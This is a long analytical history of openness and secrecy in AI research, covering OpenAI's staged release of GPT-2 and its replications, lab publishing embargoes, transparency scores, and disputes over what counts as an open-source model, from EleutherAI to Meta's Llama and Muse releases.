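According to OpenAI, its leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they had thought they could raise as a nonprofit. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It planned to share more work on safety, policy and standards, a division close to the one Bostrom had recommended. The passage gives no commercial reason for publishing less. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023), which quotes it, is a long critical history written partly by the founders of Nomic, a company that builds open AI tools and benefits when others share.

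OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, citing safety. In 2020 it withheld the weights of GPT-3 but published a detailed paper that included the mix of training text. EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind The Pile, formed that July to build a public replacement. By then, the scientists' and programmers' traditions of openness had become hard to tell apart. Most of the group's early members were software engineers and hobbyists from outside the field, and they compared their methods to the development of Linux. Yet *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) traces their commitment to openness back to the 2001 resignations, which it calls a "watershed event".

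OpenAI stopped describing how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 report gives test results but omits the model's size, design, training data, training method, hardware and computing budget. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. The GPT-3 paper had included a table of training data sources, which nobody outside OpenAI could compile for GPT-4.

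Sutskever defended the decision in an interview, saying that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that the field was competitive. He also said of OpenAI's earlier approach to sharing, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that within a few years everybody would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. His admission of error was odd, because he had himself proposed the change in January 2016.

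Keeping a model's design secret serves both safety and commercial purposes, because it slows careless developers as well as competitors. Secrecy about training data is better evidence of OpenAI's motives. A general account of where the text came from would help a dangerous developer very little, but it could help competitors and, given the lawsuits over copying, authors who might sue. This suggests that OpenAI withheld at least some information for commercial and legal reasons.

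Outside researchers objected that secrecy also creates safety risks. Ben Schmidt, an executive at Nomic, argued that people can't judge where a model is safe to use without knowing what data it was trained on. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said that as a scientist she could not rely on results she couldn't verify.

### Google DeepMind and the transparency scores

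Google had published more freely than most. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT and nearly all later language models, and OpenAI was free to use it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made publishing much harder. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One scientist could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper under the new rules. Some said managers had blocked work that would have made Google's Gemini model look bad, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

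The rules took away part of what had attracted researchers to the job. A former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish could ruin a research career. But by then, leading companies could offer some scientists very large salaries and access to computers that no university could match, so the companies depended less on publication to recruit them.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of the wider change. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average was 37 in October 2023. It rose to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies directly for information, and fell to about 41 in December 2025. Between the last two editions, Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95 in the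 latest. Part of the fall reflects stricter questions in the 2025 edition. Meta and Mistral had both released model weights for anyone to download, yet they disclosed little about how they made the models.

Not every strong developer stopped explaining its methods. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it described how it had trained the model, and it published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September. Secrecy also didn't give OpenAI a long lead, as Google and Anthropic had models of similar quality within about a year of GPT-4's release. Bostrom had pointed out that ideas also travel with staff who change jobs, and a lab that withholds its papers can't easily prevent that. If secrecy gives a leading developer only a short lead, the developer gets little of the extra time for safety work that Bostrom hoped it would have.

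### What researchers think should be public

Bostrom cites surveys that find very wide support among scientists in general for Merton's sharing norm. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant survey of AI researchers, questioning 524 authors from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in September and October 2019. Large majorities thought that researchers should always share their results and a description of their methods. Far fewer thought that they should always share trained models. Nearly 60% also thought that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publication.

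Many of the same people believed both that science should be public and that someone should check dangerous work first, so these answers don't divide simply into openness and safety. They also distinguished explaining a discovery from releasing the finished system, which is roughly where academic custom and the free-software ideal differ.

However, only about 17% of the people invited took the survey, and those who cared most about ethics may have been more likely to answer. It took place before GPT-3, ChatGPT and the embargoes at DeepMind, so it can't show whether opinions changed as labs' practices did. It covered conference authors as a whole rather than the staff who decide what a leading lab releases. Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers should share, not why they share it, so a believer in free information and a graduate student who needed citations could have given the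 same answer.

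## What happened when a lab first held back a language model for safety?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version in case people misused it. AI researchers usually put a finished model online along with the paper describing it. The fullest account of what followed is Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with people in the field. Shevlane knew of no earlier attempt, motivated by the risks of AI research, to change how researchers share their work.

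### The February announcement

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Given a few lines of text, it could continue them for a page or more. In OpenAI's showpiece example, the model wrote a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and invented a biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

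OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, which were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The company called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

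OpenAI staff had been worrying about the model for months. A senior member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That winter he used it to generate fake news about Brexit, and the samples he sent to colleagues alarmed them further.

Cameron also gave two reasons for withholding GPT-2 that had little to do with its capabilities. First, it was partly "a symbolic thing", because he expected models to improve quickly and thought researchers would need different publishing habits within five years. Second, OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the discussion before Google, which they expected to play down the risks. In January, Google had described a similar model and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting uses.

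### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm after each.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A report on its work with outside researchers, and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
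| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them.)

OpenAI released the small version under a standard open-source licence, adding only a request to use it responsibly. Anyone who downloaded it therefore had something close to Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. OpenAI could watch how people used it and decide when to release the next larger version, but it could not take back a version it had already released.

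OpenAI looked for signs of misuse online, asked experts about uses it could not see, and tracked who else was building similar models. It also gave four universities and research centres access to the unreleased versions of GPT-2. At Cornell, researchers showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a person. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

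In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. The same scores suggest that most of the risk from convincing fake text was already present when OpenAI released the middle version in August, and that holding back the largest for another three months gave people little extra protection.

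Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector used alone would need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

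By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Misuse could still have gone unnoticed, because people ran the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could not observe them, and nobody could reliably recognise the text it produced.

### The objections

Some critics appealed to the scientific norm that others must be able to check a result. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, granted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's claims, but pointed out that OpenAI had earned this trust by sharing earlier work. If other labs copied its secrecy, readers would have no way to catch the dishonest ones. He accepted that a short delay might be wise and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. OpenAI promised only to discuss the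 matter again in six months.

Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington had a more urgent reason for wanting access. He thought researchers needed the full model to learn how to detect its output, and told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it." OpenAI partly met this objection in May, when it published the sample texts and began sharing the larger versions, though only with researchers it chose.

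Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was concerned about who could afford one. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated the price of a copy. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on 8 graphics processors in a month, so a model ten times the size would need about 80. Renting a server with 8 processors cost $7.34 an hour, or roughly $5,300 a month, so the ten servers needed would cost about $50,000. He doubled that to about $100,000 to allow for mistakes.

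A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, but a small group trying to counter its propaganda probably could not. OpenAI said that few organisations could copy the model at first, but those few would include the richest. Yet Howard also saw value in delay. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to give others time to prepare before publishing the details, and he didn't want AI researchers to abandon that courtesy. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

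Other critics did not trust a company to decide what the public may have, much as the hackers in Levy's book distrusted authority. Hugh Zhang, who made the most careful case, accepted that governments must restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but thought that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let anyone alter them, and people learned to be sceptical.

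The comparison works well for a single forged picture or article. It works less well for deception at scale, which was OpenAI's worry, because a reader who knows that fake reviews exist still has to find the real ones among thousands of fakes. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, objected to the nearly universal belief that access to AI is good in itself.

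Many academics suspected that OpenAI simply wanted headlines. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8, adding, "So it's dangerous now." Howard thought these colleagues were missing the point, since every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by the model. According to Shevlane, the suspicion was hard to dispel because a powerful new ability is usually grounds for both alarm and scientific credit, so a lab that warns people about its own model also seems to be boasting. University researchers already resented industry labs for publicising their papers so effectively.

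By Cameron's account, OpenAI wanted attention, mainly to start an argument about publishing. Its February and November posts both ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. These motives don't make the safety concern insincere, since staff had discussed it in private for a long time. The press made OpenAI's claim sound bolder than it was. When the last version came out, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) repeated the phrase "too dangerous to release", which was much more definite than OpenAI's own "not sure".

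### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this type of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that the project took him 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him about $43,000 worth of computing power for free.

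Leahy called himself a "curious hacker". He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information", and that making something off limits only makes it more enticing. He also argued that people might learn to cope with online misinformation sooner if the technology were public. He invited anyone who disagreed to persuade him.

Three OpenAI employees, including its policy director Jack Clark, spoke to Leahy for about an hour. Clark described how governments spread disinformation, using Russia's campaign during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy came away with more respect for OpenAI but still leaned towards publishing. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would do little harm. He worried about far more powerful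 systems, whose makers would need time to test them and must not feel forced to hurry.

That persuaded Leahy, who gave his reasons in a second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. A LessWrong discussion with the same title quotes it at length. He argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to agree on how to handle it before then. Anyone who delayed a release risked mockery and might lose the credit, or the market, to whoever published first. Releasing his copy would add to that pressure. He concluded that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when these turn out to be wrong. He could therefore withhold the model and still stand by most of his criticism of OpenAI's decision.

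His sacrifice was smaller than it first appeared, because the copy was poor. Researchers score a language model by its perplexity, which measures how badly real text surprises it. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

In *Addendum*, Leahy reported that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on one standard test and his copy had a perplexity of 109.5. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released.

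A commenter on LessWrong therefore called Leahy's restraint "purely symbolic" and suspected him of saving face. Another participant found a Medium comment in which Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic. In the addendum published with his second essay, Leahy had already explained that he would withhold even a weak copy because he thought its flaws were easy to fix, others might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and publishing it would undermine his message. The commenter may be right about Leahy's motives, but Shlegeris had asked for a symbolic act. Leahy did not come to oppose open release in general, and he co-founded EleutherAI in 2020.

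### Gokaslan and Cohen publish theirs

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their copy online in August, when OpenAI had released every version except the largest. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that Zellers's team had trained to write and detect fake news, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data from Reddit links. Their model scored close to the original on most tests.

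In *OpenGPT-2*, a post written with two senior colleagues, Gokaslan and Cohen explained their decision to publish. They wrote that OpenAI's plan depended on the model being hard to copy. Two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it, so a great many other people could too. Zellers's work had also shown that models of this kind were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They argued that publishing would mostly help people trying to stop bad actors, who could build such a model anyway.

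The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that abusers could train such a model themselves to the conclusion that they would have one anyway. The students put the cost of training at about $50,000. After they published, a spammer could download the result for free, which must have widened the group of possible abusers. The whole project had used about $500,000 worth of computing, again donated by Google. The students removed that figure from their post after a reader objected that "you can too" applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the money had gone on unnecessary experiments, and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000.

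Google had a commercial reason to help the students. Programmers write a large model's code for a particular kind of chip, so a widely used copy of GPT-2 that ran on Google's chips would draw later researchers to them. According to Gokaslan, the Google team was happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly, because it did not want to see reports that Google was giving out "dangerous compute". The copies came partly from hacker curiosity and scientific custom, but they also owed a lot to Google's effort to sell hardware.

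### Why the delay did not last

In August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet published a full-size copy. Within weeks the Brown students published one, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that users could more easily steer towards a chosen style, such as a conspiracy forum's. Cameron admitted that these models influenced OpenAI's decision to release its own in November.

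Huang (2023) judges in *Open-source Language Models* that staged release was not particularly effective, because people with little experience and few resources came close to matching GPT-2 so soon. Shevlane calls it a partial success, since anyone who wanted to download a comparable model had to wait four to seven months. Both readings are reasonable, because a few months was enough time for the Cornell and Middlebury studies but could not have kept a dangerous model from a determined government.

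The delay lasted as long as it did partly because several companies cooperated. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open-source AI, held back its larger model until OpenAI released one of the same size. One employee told Shevlane that releasing it earlier would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work they had borrowed. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. The chip maker Nvidia published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press.

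A company can order its researchers not to publish, and it employs lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences of publishing. Universities have much less control over their staff and students. In 2020 the ICML conference accepted papers from nearly 500 organisations, and any one of those organisations with enough money and skill could have ended the delay.

The field also had no custom of consulting other developers before releasing a model. Zellers's team did not contact OpenAI before announcing Grover, though it withheld the larger versions for a time. The Brown students asked GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no answer, but never told OpenAI's policy staff what they were planning. Salesforce discussed its release with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies and other groups together, but not with OpenAI. Leahy was the exception, and even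 he changed course only after a stranger explained why a norm of restraint might matter.

### Proposals for new publication norms

The Partnership on AI hosted a dinner with OpenAI in March 2019 to discuss publication norms. The guests could not agree whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. That summer the two organisations began a longer project to draw up questions for researchers to ask themselves before releasing their work.

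NeurIPS went further in 2020, asking every author to add a statement on the possible effects of their research on society and sending some papers to ethics reviewers. According to Shevlane, the conference accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year, flagged 13 for ethical review and rejected four of those on ethical grounds. Many researchers complained that their work was too abstract to have any social impact worth discussing. Most of the statements were poor, and in 2021 the organisers relaxed the requirement. Conference reviewers also see a paper only when the work is finished, and authors have often put their code online by then.

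OpenAI tried a different method with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model closed and selling access to it as the company's first product. OpenAI could forbid certain uses, such as targeted political messaging, watch for violations and revoke access. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) recommends this approach for AI systems that some people could use safely and others could abuse. It is the opposite of Freedom 0, since the developer decides which purposes are acceptable. The developer can also change the rules after learning about a new danger, which avoids the main weakness of staged release. But this approach protects the public only while nobody publishes an equivalent model, and in GPT-3's case mainly the far higher cost of training held others back.

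### How the decision looks now

GPT-2 is weak by current standards. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019. In January 2026, in a post quoted by Simon Willison, he reported matching its performance in three hours for about $73. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Critics who said in 2019 that the model itself posed little danger have had no reason to change their minds.

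Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) cites Clark's comparison with financial traders, who may be right about what will happen and still lose money because they can't tell when. In 2026 labs withheld models far more capable than GPT-2, much as Cameron had expected, though somewhat later than the five years he had expected it to take. They didn't need students and rival researchers to agree first, because few people outside the largest companies could afford to train a copy.

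## How did "open source" come to be said of AI models?

People spoke of "open source" AI models before anyone had settled what the phrase meant. Sam Altman promised in 2015 that OpenAI's work would be open source, and in 2019 Hugh Zhang asked the company to open-source GPT-2. In software, the term refers to source code, which programmers can read, but they learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights. A developer who wants to call a model open source therefore has to decide what to publish besides the weights, and on what terms.

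### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, according to EleutherAI's own history. They ran it much like an open-source software project. Phang and colleagues, who were part of the group, describe a server that anyone could join, with no formal membership. Someone with an idea would try it out, recruit volunteers, and ask for a share of the group's donated computing power once the project looked promising. Newcomers could read almost all of a project's history before joining it.

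Phang and colleagues apply the open-source programmers' slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" to research. Strangers who can read an experiment's plans and code may spot mistakes in them. This is a more modest claim than that strangers will find a model's flaws once they have its weights.

Early members of EleutherAI wanted the public to be able to use, study and scrutinise a model like GPT-3, partly so that no company could hide its dangers. The group calls the technology "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", and objects to leaving decisions about it to the employees of a few companies that build it for profit. Its distrust of authority resembled that of the MIT hackers, but its concern with danger was newer. Members had discussed how to control advanced AI since the group began, and they thought independent researchers needed real models to work on the problem.

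EleutherAI released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest language model anyone could download, though GPT-3 was almost nine times as big. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, credit EleutherAI with first applying the term "open source" to a model of this kind, since it released training code and data along with the weights. Zhang and others had used the term earlier, but GPT-NeoX-20B gave it a strict meaning, because anyone with enough computers could in principle have retrained the model.

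Because EleutherAI worked on an open server, a better-funded lab could pick up an idea there, carry it out first and give no credit. Phang and colleagues thought working in public was worth that risk. In a short passage headed "Not Everything Should Be Public", they wrote that EleutherAI thought seriously before releasing a major model but could not vet every conversation on the server, so it relied on community norms to keep people from spreading dangerous findings. They don't explain what those norms ruled out or what happened to people who ignored them.

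EleutherAI, which now has 15 staff, became a nonprofit institute in early 2023. By then other developers were releasing large models, so it turned from producing models to studying how they learn. Its Pythia models come with snapshots from different stages of training and a record of the order of their training data. Its researchers also work on safeguards for open-weight models that would survive retraining. The group has also become more like a laboratory in how it treats newcomers. In 2022 its members were proud that people with no research experience had become core contributors within weeks, but it now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to watch.

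### Meta's changes of course

Meta had far more money than any volunteer group, and its releases did the most to make the phrase "open source AI" familiar. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, but offered them only for research and only to applicants it approved. OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with chosen researchers in much the same way. Within about a week somebody posted LLaMA's weights on a file-sharing network, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops.

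Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, let companies use it commercially and called it open source. The licence contained restrictions that an open-source software licence cannot contain. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that affected only a few very large rivals. Nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model, and a separate policy prohibited certain uses. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that neither the Open Source Initiative nor the European Union recognises Llama 2 as open source.

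In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* to accompany Llama 3.1. He recalled that large technology companies had each developed a closed version of Unix, until Linux, which anyone could modify, overtook them. He expected AI to develop in a similar way. The comparison fits how people obtain and adapt a model well, but fits how it is made poorly. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the fix to the maintainers, who may include it in the next version. Llama's users could change their own copies, but Meta trained each new version itself, on data that it did not release.

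A year later Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (Bellan, 2025) reports on another letter, in which he wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible. But he also expected it to raise new safety concerns, and said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Ilya Sutskever had privately proposed much the same policy for OpenAI in 2016.

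Meta then kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed. It launched the model in its own apps in April 2026 and let selected partners query it from their software. Nobody outside Meta could download it (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for the change and says only that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model".

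Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open-weight models in its Muse series, on 10 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes them as small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the size as 30 billion weights. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger Muse model. It chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work for any purpose.

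On the same day, Zuckerberg explained his reasons in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that superintelligence will be safe only if many people have it and can keep one another in check. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Altman and Elon Musk had defended OpenAI's openness in 2015 with a similar argument about many people having many AIs.

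This is a better argument for wide access than for open weights. A free app on Meta's servers would also give everyone the lawyer, and much of the essay is about such apps. The narrower benefit of open weights is that Meta could not later withdraw the lawyer or change whose interests it serves. Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would resume releasing "some" open source models. He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them.

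Zuckerberg's essay also defends distilling other companies' models, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Defenders of web scraping make the same argument about web pages. Meta's own Llama 2 licence had earlier banned people from using the model's output to train rivals, but the company relaxed the ban with Llama 3.1.

In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as a recent version of the model Meta had kept closed in April. It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion at each step, which makes it practical to run on a high-end desktop computer. Meta used the more exact term, "open-weight", in the title of *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence is stricter than the open-source terms on which Meta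 released its small model, Glimmer. In a lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) noted that firms selling access to the model need a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million, and that users must accept Meta's rules on acceptable use.

### What is the source code of a model?

The Open Source Initiative tried to settle the term in October 2024 with its Open Source AI Definition. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, reproduce its central requirement, which is that people must be free to:

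- use the system for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

These closely follow the four freedoms of free software, and the first is Freedom 0. The difficult requirement is that people have the system in "the preferred form for making modifications". That form is source code for a program, but for a model the Initiative asks for the weights, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release all the data. Choksi and colleagues summarise the definition as demanding full transparency of data, which is accurate if it means describing the data, but readers could take it to mean that developers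 must release the dataset.

Critics who wanted the dataset released argue that training data is to a model what source code is to a program, because the weights are a statistical product of that data. Others reply that privacy, licences and the need for consent often make full release impossible. For example, a hospital could not publish the patient records used to train a diagnostic model. Smith and colleagues, who include a member of the Initiative's staff, consider the disagreement unresolved.

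Part of the trouble is that modifying a model and studying it require different materials. People who want to change a model seldom need the original data. They fine-tune its weights, training the model a little further on their own examples at a small fraction of the original cost. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity did this to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that avoided topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and published a version that would discuss them, all without DeepSeek's dataset. But a researcher may need the data to find out whether a model was trained on the questions in a test it passed, or how it learned something false.

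Requiring developers to publish their training data also conflicts with how most of them collect it. When EleutherAI published all of The Pile, it also distributed the pirated books in Books3. Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning of purchased books partly because the company did not distribute the copies. A developer that relies on fair use to copy the web therefore has good legal reasons not to share its copies. If open source meant publishing all the data, hardly any model trained on a broad crawl could lawfully qualify. The Initiative avoided that result by accepting a description of the data instead. Even a description is risky for a developer facing lawsuits, because authors can learn from it that the developer copied their work.

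The Initiative has published a list of example systems, which Choksi and colleagues sorted by how far they meet the definition. Pythia qualified, as did OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The BigScience workshop's model, BLOOM, fell short because its licence forbids some uses, though the Initiative thought it would probably comply if the legal terms changed. Llama 3 and Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, failed because their developers gave no access to the training data. Some models under Apache 2.0 passed, some partly passed and some failed.

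A familiar open-source licence is therefore poor evidence that a model is open source. It is much better evidence for software, because anyone with the source code can read how the program works. Choksi and colleagues suggest judging models separately on "use openness", meaning what the terms allow, and "process openness", meaning how much outsiders can learn about how the developer made the model. BLOOM does better on process than on use, while the reverse is true of Grok.

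Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026. It reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published that September, that none came with the "data recipe" required by the Initiative's 2024 definition. The caption beside this result is confusing because it lists the ten criteria of the Initiative's older definition for software, which don't mention training data.

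The finding also covers only the releases that Mozilla chose as notable. Pythia and OLMo come with their training data, and the introduction to Mozilla's report praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Developers can therefore meet the definition, but the best-known ones have not. Most models that people call open source would be more accurately called open-weight.

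### What developers say moves them

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects ranged from volunteer groups to large technology companies. The developers reported social, economic and technological motives, including giving more people access to AI, promoting open science, building up an industry in their own region, and serving languages that existing models handle badly.

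The concern with languages follows from how developers gather their data, and has no obvious precedent in the hacker ethic or in Merton's norms of science. English is by far the largest language in Common Crawl's archive, so a model trained on that archive is likely to serve speakers of small languages poorly. Those speakers can do something about it only if they can obtain a model and adapt it. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has been building speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The broadcaster wants control of its own technology but rejects the idea that all information should be free.

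These interviews are good evidence of the reasons developers give for releasing their models, but weaker evidence of what leads them to do it. All fourteen projects had chosen to release their models. Developers who kept theirs closed might also say they wanted to widen access to AI, so the study can't show which motives lead to release. Linåker and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as largely anecdotal, citing for example Zuckerberg's remark that the more people use Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better".

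Nathan Lambert, who gave the Harvard lecture, helped build OLMo and has worked at Hugging Face. In Interconnects' *We disagree on what open-source AI should mean*, he sorts supporters of open models into four camps: people who want AI quickly, often because they expect to profit; scientists who want to understand it; people who want wider participation and less concentrated power; and people who care about freedom. He puts Zuckerberg in the first camp and himself in the second.

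Lambert found the fourth camp surprisingly weak. At the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI, some of the people who had defined "open source" in the 1990s complained that AI developers were neglecting freedom, by which they meant people's ability to own the technology they depend on. Eric Raymond's campaign had adopted the term "open source" partly to avoid arguing about freedom with business managers, and Lambert says the AI developers had grown used to doing without that argument. He suggests that owning a language model outright seemed unrealistic because the models need so much computing power.

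Lambert acknowledges mixed motives in his lecture slides. He writes that openness helps safety and long-term innovation and that sharing the benefits of AI "feels right". He adds that open models offered him a distinctive career when he was not yet an insider in the field. Bostrom had noted a similar career benefit from publishing papers.

### Whether users of open models form communities

Free-software programmers, whom Kelty calls a "recursive public", built and maintained their tools together. Zuckerberg's comparison of AI models with Linux would be stronger if the people who download models also built and maintained them together.

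Choksi and colleagues tested this with data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They collected records of 1,122,334 models that 247,838 authors had posted between May 2022 and December 2024, along with every public comment and proposed change. Only 94,997 models, or 8.5%, had received any comments or proposed changes, with an average of about three each. Most models quickly became obsolete, and only a few kept a community for long. Groups of users gathered around a new release and then moved on to the next, which Choksi and colleagues call nomadic behaviour.

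Some think people mostly consume AI models, where they would once have helped to write a program, because of what is being shared. A program consists of lines of text, so a stranger can correct one line, and others can see who wrote it and argue about whether it is right. A model is the fixed result of an expensive training run. A user who finds a fault cannot point to the weights that cause it, and the developer usually trains a new model rather than repairing the old one.

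The low figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. Hugging Face makes uploading easy, so its total includes many experiments that nobody expected others to join, and code-sharing sites also hold many abandoned projects. Users also talk about models elsewhere. Choksi and colleagues suggested looking at r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's model where people discuss running models on their own machines.

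Lee and colleagues took up the suggestion and collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023, soon after the LLaMA leak, to January 2025. A program grouped the posts by topic, and one researcher then read and coded 134 of the most discussed threads. Popular threads probably contain more argument than ordinary ones, and a second reader might have grouped the views differently, so the study is better evidence of which opinions exist than of how common they are.

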